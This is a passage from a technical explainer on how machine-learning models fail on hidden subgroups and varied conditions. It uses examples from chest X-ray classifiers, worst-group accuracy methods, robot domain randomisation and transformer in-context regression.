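An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and it is the kind a hospital would most want software to catch. Patients with a drain are already being treated. The overall figure of 0.87 matched the published results for this type of network, but it came mainly from patients with drains, who needed the network least.

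Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: a labelled class contains unrecognised kinds of case on which the model may perform differently. It can occur without a cue such as a drain. Another network, which detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994, found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the bone. (Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the network missed about four of them.) In a third dataset, of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The labels were part of the problem, since only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled "abnormal".

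### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 of them with drains. A network catches 95% of those and half of the other 200:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86

The network's average sensitivity is 86%, but it catches only 50% of cases in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet. Developers could raise the average to 90% by making the network catch every case among patients with drains, without helping anyone else. As with rare distinguishing levels, a group can lower the average by at most its share of the cases.

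*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group in the test set. Each group combines a correct answer with one value of a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background, because the researchers pasted most of the birds onto a matching one. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature is gender, because very few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never", which usually accompany a contradiction.

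| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group after group DRO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

These networks were standard in 2019 and their figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic still holds. Blond men make up 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training pictures, or 0.85%. An accuracy of 41.1% on a group that rare lowers average accuracy by only half a percentage point.

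The last column shows the effect of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This resembles minimising the worst regret over levels. By itself, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The networks were big enough to fit nearly every training example in every group, so no group had much loss left to reduce, and the failures appeared only on new examples. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training before the fit was perfect or, for the two image tasks, heavily penalised large weights. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by one to four points. It also needs a group label for every training example, and nobody had those labels for the chest drains.

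### Dogs of an unfamiliar breed

Worst-group accuracy covers only groups that someone has recorded and that appear in the test set. *BREEDS* tests networks only on subclasses that were absent from training, a change known as subclass shift. For example, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then have to recognise Dalmatians, for which "dog" is still the correct label.

The benchmark has four such tasks, all built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The broadest has 13 classes with 20 subclasses each, and networks train on a random half of the subclasses. To check that the tasks were fair, the researchers showed people pictures from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort pictures of unseen subclasses into one or the other. People did only slightly worse than on familiar subclasses, and on two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin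 of error. The accuracy of standard networks fell by more than 30% in most cases. Even on the easier two-class version given to people, the best network did worse than they did on unfamiliar subclasses, though it did better on familiar ones.

The networks evidently learned a category narrower than what the word "dog" covers. It included the breeds in training and anything else that shared the features that had been enough to recognise those breeds. Training on images with added noise or altered textures raised the share of accuracy that networks kept, but only by a few points at most.

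### When the input does not contain the distinction

A model can fail to treat two kinds of case differently for three reasons, each with a different remedy. Its input may not distinguish them, its training may not have required it to learn the difference, or it may have learned the difference but not use it in its answer.

If two cases produce the same input, any model has to give them the same answer, just as a forager has to treat poisonous and edible mushrooms the same way if they look identical. More training examples or finer labels can't change that. In medicine, developers can add a measurement, such as a blood test, or have the model refer these cases to a doctor.

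Medical images often reach a model without the patient's age, the type of scanner or a record of the image quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to estimate these attributes from the image, using a small set of fully documented cases to correct the estimates. They do not assume that the image determines the attribute. If the estimated probabilities for an attribute with V possible values are q, and H(q) is their entropy, which measures uncertainty, the reliability of the estimate is

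r = 1 − H(q) / log V

For an attribute with two values, reliability is 0 for a fifty-fifty guess, 0.53 for a guess made with 90% confidence, and 1 for a guess made with certainty. The method gives less weight to less reliable guesses when it adjusts the model.

Li and colleagues also cite earlier research on changes in the mix of patients. Such a change can harm a model's performance while each image still looks ordinary, so a detector for unusual images will miss it.

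### When training gives no reason to keep it

A drain is visible on an X-ray, and the signs of the collapsed lung itself usually are too. A network can still fail to learn one visible feature if another is already enough to predict the right label.

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simple two-layer network. The data have two broad classes, such as cats and dogs, each with k subclasses. Every ordinary picture contains a feature shared by its whole class, such as ear shape, and a feature of its subclass, such as a type of fur. Hard pictures, such as close-ups of fur, lack the shared feature.

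At the start, the network responds about equally to both kinds of feature. If its labels say only "cat" or "dog", training then goes as follows:

1. The common feature appears in every picture of the class, and each subclass feature in about one in k, so the response to the common feature grows about k times as fast.
2. Once that response is strong enough to classify the ordinary pictures, the loss is close to zero and learning almost stops.
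3. The response to each subclass feature is still only about 1/k as strong, too weak to outweigh the noise in a hard picture.

If pictures of 50 breeds are all labelled "dog", for example, the network's response to a poodle's coat would be roughly a fiftieth of its response to the ear shape that all the breeds share. The network gets almost all ordinary test pictures right but a substantial share of the hard ones wrong, and no practical amount of further training helps. If the labels name the breed instead, each breed's own feature appears as often within its label as the shared feature does. The network then learns both and rarely makes errors, even on hard pictures.

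The theorem assumes that training contains no hard pictures, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the effect. Their experiments show that finer labels help only up to a point. They trained networks on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, first with labels of varying fineness and then on 11 broad classes. Error on the broad classes fell clearly while there were fewer than about 1,000 fine labels, then rose as the labels became finer. Randomly assigned labels did worst, so the benefit comes from meaningful subdivisions and not merely from having more labels.

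Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, found cases where fine labels made small networks worse. They trained each network on either two broad classes or their eight subclasses, then tested it on the broad ones. Fine labels helped when there was little data for the size of the network. With more data, the extra work of separating the subclasses interfered with the broad classification, and networks trained on broad labels did better.

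The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the subclasses were grouped. To tell animals from vehicles, a network can rely on paws or wheels, and the boundary between cats and dogs is irrelevant. If one class instead contains cats and trucks and the other dogs and cars, the boundary between cats and dogs is part of the task. Fine labels never helped on the first task, where subclass boundaries were mostly irrelevant, but consistently helped on the second, where they coincided with the class boundaries. An earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), reported a compatible result. The benefit of fine labels shrank as the number of broad classes grew, and on one standard dataset it was negligible beyond 15.

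These results are for average accuracy, so fine labels could still help with a rare subclass. A hospital might accept a slightly lower average to get a network that recognises untreated patients, but none of these experiments measures that trade-off.

### When the model keeps it but does not use it

A network trained with one label for two kinds of case sometimes still distinguishes them internally. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs shared one label, cats and ships another, and so on. They trained a network on the five merged labels until it made no training errors. Its internal values for the pictures formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each consisted of two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. A simple classifier trained on these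 internal values, with the smaller clusters as labels, sorted new pictures into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about what the same type of network achieves when it trains on all ten labels.

A network is probably more likely to keep a distinction when the label groups together things that look different, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the theorem about cats and dogs. Aeroplanes and dogs have little in common, so a network can hardly learn their shared label without learning to recognise each of them. Poodles and terriers, however, share enough features for a network to learn the label "dog" without telling them apart.

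If the network still represents the distinction internally, developers may not need to retrain all of it. A typical classifier turns each input into a list of internal values, called features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the features, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group.

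| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on which identities the comment mentions. The method roughly matches group DRO and needs group labels only for the small set. Fitting the new layer is also quick, taking minutes on a single graphics processor for a dataset of 1.2 million images.

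Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation further by training a network on birds that always appeared on their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on mixed backgrounds but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but had been giving too much weight to the background. However, it had already been trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of that ability. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) cites a finding that an ImageNet network reaches about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when only a new last layer is trained on the birds. The grey-background result is therefore weak evidence about what networks learn from biased data alone.

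### When a new last layer is not enough

A new last layer can use only the features that the network already computes. To test when those include the right one, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture below. The lower picture always determined the right answer. When the digit agreed with it in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained only on those pictures. When the digit always agreed, this still worked if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. Retraining the last layer is therefore most likely to fail when a shortcut always works in training and the real feature is much more complex than the shortcut. The same may be true of the CoinRun agent whose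 internal features did not seem to capture the coin.

Some features also respond to two things at once. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* In the training data, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion, and no malignant case did. They digitally added patches to malignant cases in the images outside the training data.

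| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The new layer missed far fewer cancers but raised many more false alarms. Part of this is probably because it was more likely to answer "malignant" for any image, since it trained on equal numbers of benign and malignant images, while the original training set had more than seven benign images for each malignant one. Le and colleagues also found some features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. Changing the weight of such a feature can't separate the lesion from the patch.

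Other distinctions disappear before the last layer. Hameed and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.0% to 88.6% by selecting features from every layer of the network. The gain on a set of skin images was similar but within the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about two points. In the *BREEDS* tasks, training a new last layer on the unfamiliar subclasses recovered part of the lost accuracy, but training the whole network on them recovered more. The difference roughly measures what the original features lacked.

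The new layer also needs to be trained on data in which the groups are better balanced. Some researchers had reported gains even when the small set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on the same four datasets and found no gain over ordinary training when the groups were no better balanced. Successful methods that seemed not to need group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

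*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that balancing the data may change nothing. Suppose two groups of patients have the same diagnosis, and the shares of each group that fall in any region of the network's feature space differ by at most ε. Any last layer gives the right answer in some region of that space, so its accuracy on the two groups can differ by at most ε. If ε is 0.02, rebalancing cannot open or close an accuracy gap of more than two percentage points.

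Treating several groups as one category is a fault only if the groups need different answers. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments with chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. With skin images, leaving out one of the source collections made the model almost 10% less accurate on it. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it predicted whether more data from that group would help. The separation between the groups in the network's features predicted this better, and the researchers then used it to choose fine-tuning data for two foundation models (large, general-purpose pretrained models) that handle both images and text.

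### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

All these repairs require knowing the group first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find one. Experts can list the subclasses in advance and label the test set accordingly, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but a rare and dangerous subclass may produce too few errors to stand out. Finally, a program can sort the cases into clusters and flag the clusters with high error rates for a person to inspect.

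Even a basic clustering program largely separated collapsed-lung patients with drains from those without. Patients with drains made up 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few. The program failed on the limb X-rays, where the two clusters contained nearly the same share of each known subclass.

Newer programs use better search methods. *AIA²* (2026), for example, clusters texts by both their content and the model's predictions, because content alone would group similar texts whether or not the model handles them well, and predictions alone would group unrelated texts. But many such programs search the model's own features, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these features may not contain the distinction the search needs, since training pushes a network to discard whatever is irrelevant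 to its labels. Such a search is best at finding groups that a new last layer could already separate, and worst at finding groups that the network never learned to tell apart.

These programs are also hard to evaluate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common score that counts how many of the ten most typical members of each discovered group belong to a known failing group, so someone must already have labelled the failing group. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most existing benchmarks use whole-image labelling and simplified correlations like those in Waterbirds. Such correlations are probably easier to find than an unsuspected subclass in a hospital's records.

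Li and colleagues ask about attributes that doctors can name, such as age or image quality, instead of searching the features blindly. They added their estimated groups to five existing training methods on three sets of medical images. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, although average performance across the classes fell in four. The exception was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. On skin lesions, which the models sorted into seven types, the best combination raised worst-group accuracy from 39.1% to 49.4%, so it still misclassified about half of the cases in that group.

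## What goes wrong when one policy is trained for too many conditions?

A policy trained for many conditions can be somewhat wrong in nearly all of them, like the hypothetical robot that pushed every box with 6 units of force when the boxes needed 2 or 10. The chest X-ray network, by contrast, did well on one kind of case and badly on another. Most of the evidence about such policies comes from robotics, where designers vary the training conditions on purpose.

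### What domain randomisation optimises

Robots learn slowly and break easily, so designers usually train their policies in simulation. But a simulator's friction, motor strength and delays never exactly match the real robot's. Domain randomisation is meant to cover these errors by choosing new random values for these properties in each training episode. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

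Let ξ stand for one draw of the properties, p for the distribution they come from, and J(π; ξ) for the reward that policy π earns under ξ. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

maximise E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

The robot that eventually runs the policy has only one ξ, and the formula gives it no more weight than p does. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if p puts almost no probability near it. (The same averaging can let an agent with a proxy goal pass training when distinguishing levels are rare.)

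Training on a wider range of conditions covers larger errors in the simulator, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions two drawbacks: the learning problem gets harder, and the policy may become more conservative. Longer training won't remove the conservatism, because the policy that performs best on average is itself conservative. If the problem is only harder to learn, a good policy exists but training has failed to find it.

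### One action for every robot

Conservatism is easiest to see in an invented example with a single number. A robot has a property f that its policy cannot observe. The policy chooses an action u and pays a cost of (u − f)². If f is equally likely to be anywhere in the training range, the average cost of a fixed action is

(u − midpoint)² + (width of the range)² / 12

The best fixed action is therefore the midpoint. Training on f from 0 to 2 gives u = 1, and training on f from 0 to 4 gives u = 2.

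| Robot's f | Cost after training on 0 to 2 | Cost after training on 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |

The policy trained on the narrow range is perfect on a robot with f = 1, while the one trained on the wide range isn't. Both do badly on a robot with f = 4, but the narrow-range policy's loss is more than twice as high. Whether widening the range helps depends on which robots the policy is used on. It raises the average loss from 0.33 to 1.33 if their f is spread evenly from 0 to 2, but lowers it from 2.33 to 1.33 if f is spread evenly from 0 to 4.

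The compromise in this example is halfway between the extremes, but it moves towards caution when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a fast step earns a reward of 1 on a dry floor and −10 on a wet one, because the robot falls, while a slow step earns 0.5 on either. If one training floor in five is wet, fast steps average 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the robot learns to walk slowly everywhere. In a building where the floors are always dry, it then earns half the reward it would get by walking fast.

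Sometimes no single compromise works at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider a system whose state x follows

next x = a·x + u

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, x grows by 10% at every step. A controller that sets u = k·x stabilises the system only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1 that requires a negative k, and for a = −1.1 a positive one. Splitting the difference gives k = 0, which does nothing, and both systems run away.

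### A humanoid and three ranges

Real robots have many hidden properties, and varying them modestly during training can help more than it hurts. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balances a pendulum. A policy trained with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10% averaged 643 over 1,000 randomised test episodes, while one trained with fixed values averaged 440. The randomised policy scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, but its training episodes were more varied.

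The clearest sign that a range can be too wide comes from Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg, and compared three sets of ranges. Each set covered about ten properties, and the table shows two of them. The error is the typical difference between the robot's commanded and actual forward speed.

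| Ranges | Mass of each body part, relative to normal | Communication delay | Forward-speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Intermediate | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0 to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Error was about a third larger with the wide ranges than with the intermediate ones, and 70% larger with the narrow ranges. The intermediate figure matches the paper's figure for a walk at 0.8 m/s in a second simulator, with the robot's properties set to normal. If the ranges were compared in that simulator, its slightly different physics may be why the narrow ranges did so badly even on a normal robot.

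Cha and colleagues attribute the loss from wide ranges to conservative behaviour. The comparison can't establish that, because it includes only three sets of ranges, and nearly all the properties widened together. The loss was also limited to forward speed, while sideways walking and turning were about equally accurate with all three sets.

Another result from the same study suggests that broader training does not always reduce precision. Cha and colleagues replaced most of the randomised properties with a small neural network that pushed on the robot's joints according to the robot's current state. The network got new random weights in every episode, and half of the simulated robots received no pushes. This method produces stranger disturbances than any change of mass or friction, yet the forward-speed error fell to 0.134 m/s. When the real robot walked on a thick gym mat, it fell over with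 every policy trained by ordinary randomisation but kept walking with every policy trained by the new method.

The ordinary ranges were also too narrow in one respect, because nobody had varied the springiness of the joints. When the researchers added springs to the simulated joints and set a target speed of 0.8 m/s, the policies from ordinary randomisation averaged 0.00 m/s and those from the new method averaged 0.36 m/s. A training set can therefore be too wide in one property, such as mass, and still leave out another, such as springy joints.

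### When the right action never changes

Training a policy on a wide range of conditions can hurt even when the conditions don't require a compromise. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues varied only the background colour in Cartpole, a game in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart (*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Colour doesn't affect the physics, so the same policy is best for every background.

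Researchers trained one agent on a white background and others on random background colours, for the same number of steps. When the colours came from an eighth of the full range, the randomised agent learned more slowly than the one trained on white. When they came from half of the range, it also ended up with a lower score, and its score varied a lot from colour to colour. Its internal features also differed between colours, as if it had been learning the same task several times. In a car-racing game with the full range of colours, the randomised agent failed to learn.

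One remedy was to train on a white background alone and penalise the network whenever recolouring an image changed its features. This agent learned at the normal speed and scored consistently across colours, regardless of the range of colours used. The method relies on designers knowing that colour is irrelevant, so it can't be applied to the mass of a robot's leg, which the policy should take into account.

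Uniform sampling also makes wide ranges hard to learn from. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength ranged from 8 to 20. Landing is harder with a weaker engine. Agents trained on the whole range never learned to handle weak engines, while agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range, including at strengths they hadn't trained on. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, agents trained with uniform sampling learned good behaviour and later lost it. In a reaching task with eight randomised properties, results varied widely between training runs.

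Active domain randomisation replaces uniform sampling with a second learner that proposes conditions. This learner earns reward when a classifier can tell the agent's behaviour under those conditions from its behaviour in a reference environment, on the theory that a noticeable difference means the agent can't yet handle them. In the landing task, the learner spread its proposals roughly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones. On two real robot arms, policies trained this way performed at least as well as those trained with uniform sampling, and more consistently.

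This method has the same weakness as training on the levels with the lowest reward. Mehta and colleagues first let engine strength go down to 6, but below about 8 a safe landing is almost impossible. The method concentrated its proposals in that range, and the agent learned nothing useful until the researchers noticed and raised the lower limit. Uniform sampling would also have spent part of its training on these landings, but without anyone noticing.

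### Training indoors for an outdoor match

If breadth makes learning harder, an agent might do better in noisy conditions after practising without noise than after practising with it. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect. Its title compares the effect to learning tennis on a calm indoor court before playing in the wind.

The researchers rebuilt PacMan, Pong and Breakout on small grids and made 60 variants. For the noisy versions, they took the probabilities of moving from each game state to every other, added random numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and rescaled the results. They used N(0, 0.1) for low noise and N(0, 0.5) for high noise. The noise allowed some moves that are impossible in the ordinary game. One set of agents trained and played in the noisy game, while the other trained in the ordinary game and encountered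 the noise only in the test. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

In many variants of all three games, at both noise levels, agents trained in the ordinary game scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy one. The same thing happened with a more meaningful change to PacMan, where agents trained against ordinary ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents on each side even a small difference would be. The paper shows the size of the advantage only in graphs.

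An agent that had found the best policy for the noisy game could not do worse in it than an agent trained elsewhere. The effect must therefore come from how the agents learn. Bono and colleagues compared the combinations of state and action that the agents had tried. Agents trained in the ordinary game did as well or better when both sets had tried much the same combinations, but agents trained in the noisy game tended to do better when the combinations differed, presumably because the others had never encountered situations that mattered in the test.

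That explanation accounts better for when the effect should disappear than for why it exists. The rank correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward was also weak, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong, or about 18% and 7% of the variation in ranks. The sign is puzzling too, because reward difference is defined as the ordinary-game agents' score minus the others', so the explanation predicts a negative correlation. A plausible cause of the effect is that noise makes the outcome of each move a less reliable guide to its value. Most of these agents kept a table of estimated values and updated it at a fixed rate, so a few lucky or unlucky outcomes could throw the estimates off at any point in training.

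Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to control a simulated pair of walking legs. The table gives the average scores on tests that included the variation in the first column.

| What varied in the test | Trained without variation | Trained with the same variation |
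|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the actions | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Random errors in the observations | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Mass, wind, friction and gravity, fixed within each episode | 3,229 | 2,985 |

Training with noisy actions or observations clearly helped, and it barely reduced performance in tests without noise. The Indoor-Training Effect is therefore not a general rule, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show when the effect occurs. Training on varied bodies and weather brought no clear benefit, as the difference in the last row is within the variation between runs. These conditions were hidden and stayed the same for a whole episode, and the networks had no memory with which to infer them.

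### Can memory remove the compromise?

In the quadratic example, a sensible robot that observes its cost after every action would not keep choosing u = 2. It tries 2 and observes a cost of 4, so f must be 0 or 4. It then tries 2.1. If the cost falls to 3.61, f is 4, and if the cost rises to 4.41, f is 0. From the third step on, its cost is zero. The same two trials work for any f, so a policy with memory incurs a cost only while it is identifying f.

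A controller with memory can also stabilise the system that no fixed k could. Fujinami and colleagues set u to −0.21 times the previous state. When a is 1.1, x keeps its sign from one step to the next, and when a is −1.1, its sign alternates. In both cases x has the same sign two steps later, so u opposes the growth, and x eventually shrinks by about 15% per step without the controller explicitly estimating a.

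*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. It compares the policy with memory that does best on average across all simulated environments with the best policy for the real one. Over H steps, the first policy can fall short of the second by at most H. If there are finitely many environments and each pair differs clearly somewhere, the shortfall grows no faster than the cube of log H. If the environments are harder to tell apart, or form an infinite but smooth range, it grows roughly like √H. Leaving out constants, √H is 10% of the maximum over 100 steps and 1% over 10,000, so the shortfall per step from training on many environments shrinks as the robot gains experience.

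The proof assumes that the real environment is among the simulated ones, that training finds the best policy, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other in a limited time. Without the last condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H. For example, a humanoid that has to fall over to learn that the floor is slippery can't use that knowledge if it can't get up again.

Recent experiments mostly support the reply. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) added memory to two existing controllers for simulated robots and tested them on 2,400 robots whose joints, limbs or density differed from those in training. Both controllers did better with memory, although the improvement was uncertain for one of them in an obstacle course. *LocoFormer* (2025) built a single policy that controls a variety of real legged and wheeled robots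 and adapts to each using a long record of its recent experience. *Physical AI* describes related evidence from policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real data. The best policies could distinguish the two kinds of data, and a modest visual difference between them helped.

A policy also compromises when it can't tell which condition it is in. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) studies robots that learn from human demonstrations recorded with different low-level controllers. Each controller calls for a different strategy, but the robot's ordinary observations don't reveal which controller is active, so the policy averages conflicting strategies. The paper proposes giving the policy a description of the controller and a history of its own interactions.

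The TOCABI results are the main evidence against relying on memory. Those policies had a memory network that compressed past observations into 24 numbers, yet the wide ranges still gave a larger error than the intermediate ones. The network was trained partly to reconstruct hidden quantities such as the robot's speed and foot contacts, but not its mass or friction, so the policy may never have learned to identify the robot it was controlling. It may also have needed longer training on the wide ranges. Either way, a policy with a memory still has to learn to use it, and a wider range makes that harder.

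Sharing a policy can even help with learning. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) trained one policy on six humanoid robots to get up after a fall and compared it with specialist policies for each robot. The shared policy succeeded more than 58% of the time on all seven robots tested, and more than 80% on four of them. Sharing reduced performance only modestly overall, and on one robot the shared policy could get up although the specialist never learned to.

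### Measuring the robot first

A policy can infer its conditions while it runs, but engineers can also narrow them down beforehand. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends this for precise or fast tasks. A policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the normal robot. Lee advises measuring the important properties as accurately as is practical and randomising only the remaining uncertainty. The randomised values should also reflect how the properties are related, because implausible combinations can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter. Designers should then test the policy on both the normal robot and settings left out of training.

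In the quadratic example, an engineer who measures f to within 0.5 can choose an action with a loss of at most 0.25. But if the measurement is off by 3, the loss is 9, whereas the action learned from the range 0 to 4 has a loss of at most 4 within that range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* makes a similar distinction: conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise it reduces performance unnecessarily.

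## Can a single experiment show both failures?

The evidence so far comes from very different systems, with mazes for narrow training and X-rays and robots for broad training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) produced both failures in one kind of network by changing only the number of different problems in its training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on small regression problems. Networks trained on few problems could not solve new ones. Training on many problems let the networks solve new ones, but they did worse on the old problems than a method fitted to those problems would have.

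### One task per prompt

Each problem, or task, is a hidden list w of eight slopes. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task. Each example has an input x, which is eight random numbers, and an output y, which is w·x plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The network predicts every output from the examples before it. Its parameters stay fixed while it reads, so it must infer the slopes from the prompt. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

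Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution, and every training prompt used one of them. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the prompts. The researchers then tested it on new prompts for the M training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the same distribution. Every network in the main comparison trained on 128 million prompts, so a larger M meant fewer prompts per task.

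### Two ways to estimate a slope

In this setting, researchers can calculate the best possible answer for either test. If the task is certainly one of the M training tasks, the best estimate is a weighted average of them,

estimate = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_M w_M

where the weights add up to 1 and each aᵢ is proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error on the examples so far when task i is used to predict them, and σ² is the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. The shorter name "memorising estimator" fits because using it requires knowing all M training tasks.

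If the task can be any draw from the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression,

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, strongly at first and less as examples accumulate. The training tasks do not appear in the formula at all.

The difference is easiest to see with a single slope. Let every input be 1, and let the noise and the distribution of slopes both have a variance of 1. After n examples, ridge is then the sum of the outputs divided by n + 1. Suppose that the training slopes were 1 and 3, and that the noise happens to be zero in the examples that follow. If the true slope is 3, the first output is 3. Slope 3 fits it exactly and slope 1 misses by 2, so their weights are in the ratio of 1 to e⁻², or 0.135. The memorising estimator gives

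(1 × 3 + 0.135 × 1) / 1.135 = 2.76

while ridge gives only 3/2 = 1.5. The table adds a longer prompt and a slope that training never contained.

| True slope | Examples | Memorising estimator | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.76 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.00 | 4.5 |

When the true slope is 5, the memorising estimator stays near 3 no matter how many examples it gets. Extra examples push the weight on slope 1 towards zero, which only increases the estimator's confidence in the wrong slope. The weights have to add up to 1, so they compare the training slopes with each other, and the estimate doesn't reflect that both fit badly. When the learned categories are the training tasks themselves, narrow training forces every prompt into one of those tasks or a blend of them.

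Ridge is wrong in all four rows, but its error shrinks with more examples. But if the slope in deployment is always 1 or 3, ridge needs nine examples to do about as well as the memorising estimator does with one.

### What the transformers learned

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' errors closely matched those of the memorising estimator. They did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression.

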